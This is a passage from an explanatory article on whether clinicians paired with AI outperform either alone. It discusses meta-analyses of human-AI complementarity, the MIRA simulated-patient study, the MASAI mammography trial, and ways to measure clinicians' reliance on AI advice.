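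Mock jurors who read a short description may decide differently from a real jury that hears witnesses and deliberates for days. AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet, notes that the experiment didn't test whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. That case matters for over-reliance because a radiologist might see a bleed on her first reading, then change her mind when the AI reports nothing. Her first reading would then be evidence that she was right before deferring to the AI.

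Reading first without the AI also helps researchers, because most clinics never collect the radiologist's first opinion. If radiologists saved that reading before opening the AI's output, a hospital could calculate switch rates from routine work. Once later tests had established the diagnoses, it could also calculate RAIR and RSR. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and colleagues also expect the first reading to reduce anchoring and automation bias, though they acknowledge that two readings may take longer. Their experiment measured jurors' opinions and didn't test whether radiologists become more accurate.

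The legal setting could also distort the first readings. A radiologist who knows that a court may compare her two opinions might make the first vague enough to fit any AI output. Investigators could reduce this by asking for a specific answer, such as a probability for each finding, and could detect it by checking whether first readings become less definite after the hospital starts to save them.

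## Pooled studies: does the pair beat the clinician or the AI alone?

Most of the studies so far asked whether clinicians do better with an AI than without one. Complementarity is a harder test, because the pair also has to beat the AI alone. The result depends on the cases, the users and the AI, so one experiment can't show whether pairs usually pass. Researchers have therefore pooled the results of many experiments.

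### Experiments from many fields

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Participants included doctors, as well as students and crowd workers doing tasks far from medicine. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To combine results on different scales, the researchers converted them to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

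People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But on average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two (g, 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creating content, such as text or images | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
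| Person better than the AI | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

Most diagnostic experiments in medicine ask clinicians to choose among options, so the second row is the most relevant to them. The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. Vaccaro and colleagues cite two experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with it, so they gained more but still did worse than the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. A simpler explanation for the losses may be that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and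 someone who accepts only some of a better adviser's corrections will usually score between their own accuracy and the adviser's. The dermatologists, for example, went from 63.9% to 64.9% with an AI that scored 79%.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. From 420 papers, mostly new, they again found that people did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), but that pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The agents may have missed or misread some studies, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The second result comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others didn't measure the AI alone.

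Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. The later result is weak evidence that explanations help, because the experiments that included them may have differed in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for testing many factors.

### Fifty-two clinical studies

Clinical research seems to follow the same pattern. In a Hindustan Times opinion article, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta reports an analysis of 52 studies. Clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the pairs beat both the clinician and the AI. Gupta doesn't give a margin of error or name the analysis, which may be *Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues cited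 in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes a healthcare review, possibly the same analysis, which found that AI often improves clinicians' performance but that pairs rarely beat both the clinician and the AI.

Five imaginary studies show how both of Gupta's figures can be true.

| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Pair | Gain over the clinician | Difference from the better of the two |
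|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 85 | 80 | +10 | −5 |
| B | 75 | 90 | 87 | +12 | −3 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 86 | +6 | +6 |
| D | 82 | 80 | 88 | +6 | +6 |
| E | 78 | 88 | 79 | +1 | −9 |

The pairs outperformed clinicians alone by an average of 7 points, but only two of the five pairs beat both the clinician and the AI alone. Clinicians gained most in studies A and B, where the AI was much better than they were, but the AI's strength also made it harder for the pair to beat.

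Coming first in fewer than half of the studies may be a better result for the pair than it sounds. If the clinician, the AI and the pair were equally accurate, the pair would come first by chance in only about a third of studies. Counting winners also gives the same weight to a loss of half a point as to a loss of 9 points.

The cases investigators choose affect the result. As in the earlier example of 100 cases, the pair can score higher than either alone if the clinician and the AI make different mistakes. A test set with many images that the AI misreads but radiologists don't gives the pair more room to do so. If most cases are easy for both, the pair has little room to improve on either.

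Results also depend on the comparator. Clinicians who can't use their normal reference sources will seem to gain more from an AI than they would in practice. Comparing the pair with the better of two measured scores also puts the pair at a disadvantage, because the higher score tends to overstate true performance. If a clinician and an AI both truly score 80, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 3 points, the higher score will average 81.7. A pair that also truly scores 80 will then seem to fall 1.7 points short on average. This bias can't explain large losses, but it could make some pairs that are slightly better than either the clinician or the AI alone appear worse.

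Finally, disappointing studies may remain unpublished. In both of their analyses, Vaccaro and colleagues found that smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, a common sign of this problem. They found no clear sign of it when they compared the pair with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The seven-point gain for clinicians may therefore be an overestimate, but publication bias is a less likely explanation for the rarity of complementarity.

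Clinical studies of language models are still too few to pool usefully. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies. In the two that measured combined scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians using a model scored an average of 4.9 percentage points higher than clinicians alone (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). But the prediction interval, the estimated range for the true effect in a new study, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, the pair did not always beat it.

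Physicians working with AI roughly matched the AI alone in one small study and beat it in another. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians scored 29.0 alone and 33.6 with AI on five cases, while the AI alone scored 33.8. (The paper calls the physicians' gain a 116.1% improvement, but it is 16%.) In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals judged the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of AI drafts revised by physicians received a high rating, compared with 65% of explanations by physicians alone and 53% by the AI alone. Revising a draft is a creative task, so this result fits the 2024 meta-analysis.

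### Should the clinician or the AI be the comparator?

Some researchers compare the pair with unaided clinicians because law and hospital policy usually leave the decision to a clinician. A hospital considering buying an AI therefore has to choose between clinicians with it and clinicians without it. The AI's own score can badly mislead that hospital, as the 2024 GPT-4 trial showed. Vaccaro and colleagues also consider the gain over people alone a suitable measure where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. In such settings, a clinician may prevent rare but very harmful errors, which barely affect average accuracy.

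This argument assumes that the clinician's role is fixed. In study E, a hospital that looked only at the gain over clinicians working alone would see a small success but not learn that the clinicians had rejected most of what the AI could offer. The clinician's role can also change. Gupta notes that in 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a system that gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes within limits that clinicians set.

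Others therefore want the AI alone to be a standard comparator. Without it, investigators can't tell whether the clinician makes the final decisions more or less accurate than the AI's own answers. The pooled results suggest that the pair often does worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the clinician, which should be the case more often as AI improves. In most experiments the comparison takes little extra work, because the AI has already answered the cases and investigators only have to score its answers. With a language model, they also need to decide in advance which information and prompt it receives.

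Recent tests of AI without a clinician have strengthened this case. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced physicians who had the same records of real emergency patients in Boston. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) says the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model worked from text alone. Investigator Raj Manrai told KIOS that no one involved thought the findings supported replacing doctors.

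### MIRA and its simulated patients

A larger comparison tested an AI that also had to gather the information itself. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built MIRA, a system that works inside a simulated electronic health record. It questions a patient by text, orders and interprets tests, makes a diagnosis, and prescribes medicines or schedules surgery. The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a database of real American hospital records. A second AI played each patient, using the history in that patient's notes.

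MIRA was right in 87.8% of 311 cases. Four board-certified physicians who shared the same cases were right in 78.1%. A second group of six physicians, four of them still in training, was right in 71.1%. The physicians used the same simulated record and questioned the same artificial patient as MIRA. Ferber and colleagues found that the patient's answers matched in 99.4% of 622 pairs of differently worded questions, and they found no conversation in which it revealed the diagnosis too early.

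These checks make the simulation a fair test of how well MIRA and the physicians solved the same text-based cases, but not a good test of emergency care. The histories came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they have worked out what was wrong, so the relevant symptoms may already stand out. Ferber and colleagues reply that this would affect MIRA and the physicians equally, but a language model may benefit more from a tidy written history than a doctor who is used to seeing and examining patients. Hospital records also contain results only for tests the real doctors ordered, so those doctors had already shaped the evidence.

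All 311 patients had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia, so the comparison can't show how often MIRA would diagnose appendicitis in someone with harmless stomach pain. Ferber and colleagues also think it unlikely that MIRA's language model was trained on the MIMIC-IV records, but they can't rule it out.

The physicians may have been at a disadvantage. The board-certified group ordered 28% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, compared with 51% for MIRA, perhaps because the software was unfamiliar. The group also had only four physicians, so the 78.1% result is weak evidence about physicians in general, even if the p-value is small.

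A board-certified physician checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no dangerous drug interactions, allergy conflicts or unsafe opioid doses. This is encouraging, but with only 56 patients, the true rate of any one of these errors could still be about 5%.

Nobody tested physicians working with MIRA, so the study can't show whether a supervising physician would lower its accuracy or catch its mistakes. The results do support including the AI alone as a comparator, because a pair that scored 82% would have beaten the physicians but lost to the AI. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, MIRA's underlying model was already outdated by the time of publication, so the AI's score would also need updating.

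### Patients' outcomes

For Gupta, "the real question is whether patients actually do better". A more accurate diagnosis doesn't help a patient if the treatment stays the same, and it does harm if it leads to treatment for a disease that would never have caused trouble. Comparing outcomes also avoids relying on an expert panel's opinion of the right answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits but usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes. Measuring only task performance can mislead, because in the Kenyan trial clinicians recorded better diagnoses without a detectable fall in treatment failure.

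The main objection is that developers have usually replaced the AI by the time serious outcomes appear. Investigators also can't tell from outcomes alone whether a disappointing result came from poor advice or from clinicians who ignored good advice, so they still need to measure reliance.

Reader studies have good reason to score the AI alone, because doing so takes little effort and puts no patient at risk. But an AI outperforming clinicians on past cases isn't enough reason for a hospital to replace them. The hospital would first need a trial in which the AI did part of their work.

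### Dividing the cases

If clinicians often use advice poorly, a hospital could instead divide the cases between them and the AI, as Agarwal and colleagues propose for chest X-rays. Radiologists in their study did worse when the AI's output was uncertain, so the AI could read the cases where its confidence is high, and radiologists could read the rest without seeing its output.

Suppose an AI is confident about 700 of 1,000 X-rays and uncertain about 300.

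| Who reads the X-rays | Correct when the AI is confident (of 700) | Correct when the AI is uncertain (of 300) | Total correct | X-rays a radiologist reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 658 (94%) | 240 (80%) | 898 | 1,000 |
| AI alone | 679 (97%) | 180 (60%) | 859 | 0 |
| Radiologist with AI advice | 665 (95%) | 231 (77%) | 896 | 1,000 |
| AI reads confident cases, radiologist reads the rest | 679 (97%) | 240 (80%) | 919 | 300 |

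In this example, dividing the cases is more accurate than using either the radiologist or the AI alone, even though the radiologist never uses the AI's advice. The radiologist also reads 70% fewer cases. But this gain in accuracy depends on the AI being more accurate than the radiologist in the cases it handles. If it were right in only 92% of them, the total would fall to 884, below the radiologist alone.

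Few experiments have tested a planned division of work between human and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three in their 2024 analysis. On average, the pair did slightly better in these than the better of the human or AI alone (g = 0.22, confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had significantly better results than those without. However, these experiments may have differed in other ways, and many divided a task into parts instead of dividing the cases.

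### MASAI

The MASAI trial tested a more cautious arrangement in breast screening, in which a radiologist still read every mammogram. Normally two radiologists read each one. Lund University explains that in the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. This reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

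The latest results concern interval cancers, which appear after a screening round that didn't find them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a rate 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, narrowly met that standard. The rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce, although ecancer presents the 12% as an established reduction.

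The trial's sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This difference needs careful interpretation, because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if just as many appear later. If the AI group had found its 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but had the control group's rate of interval cancers (those that appear between screenings), 1.76 per 1,000, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the women. However, sensitivity rose only for invasive cancers, not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are less likely to become dangerous.

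MASAI is good evidence that an AI can safely take over part of the decision about who reads which images, at least as measured by interval cancers. It doesn't test complementarity, because no group relied on the AI alone. It also can't show whether the risk scores or the marks on the images were responsible for the results, since radiologists in the AI group had both. It doesn't test the proposal that an AI should read some cases without a radiologist.

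### Reliance when the AI assigns the cases

Measures of reliance describe what a user does with advice, so they apply only where a user receives some.

| Who reads the case | What investigators can measure |
|---|---|
| AI alone | The AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps, but no measure of reliance |
| Clinician who can't see the AI's output | The clinician's accuracy, but no measure of reliance on a particular answer |
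| Clinician who sees the AI's output from the start | Agreement rate, and over-reliance in the traditional sense |
| Clinician who answers before and after seeing the output | Also switch rate, RAIR, RSR and, for numerical answers, weight of advice |

MASAI's published results show how well the whole arrangement worked, but not how often radiologists followed the AI's marks, so they don't fit any of the reliance measures in the table.

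Even where the measures apply, investigators can't compare them directly with results from ordinary reader studies, because the AI has already sorted the cases. Very few of the mammograms it scores as low risk will show cancer, so the radiologist and the AI will usually agree on them regardless of how the radiologist uses the advice, and RAIR and RSR will depend on a few disagreements.

A radiologist who knows that low-risk mammograms go to a single reader can infer the AI's rating from the assignment, so she may look at them less carefully even if she never sees the score. To measure this, investigators could mix some randomly chosen low-risk mammograms, unlabelled, with high-risk ones for single readers, and compare how often the radiologists find cancer in these and in the other low-risk mammograms.

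When the AI handles some cases alone, whoever writes the assignment rule decides when to rely on it, instead of the clinician. Investigators can still apply Guo and colleagues' two losses to that rule. Giving the AI too many or too few cases is a reliance loss, and giving it the right number but the wrong ones is a discrimination loss. To estimate either, investigators need answers from both the AI and a clinician on the same cases, so they would have to send a random sample of the AI's cases to clinicians as well.

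That sample may have to be large. If the AI misses one cancer in every 1,000 mammograms it doesn't send to a radiologist, a radiologist who checks 1,000 of them and never misses a cancer still has a 37% chance of finding none. Screening programmes can also use interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, by looking up whether the AI sent the earlier mammogram to a radiologist.
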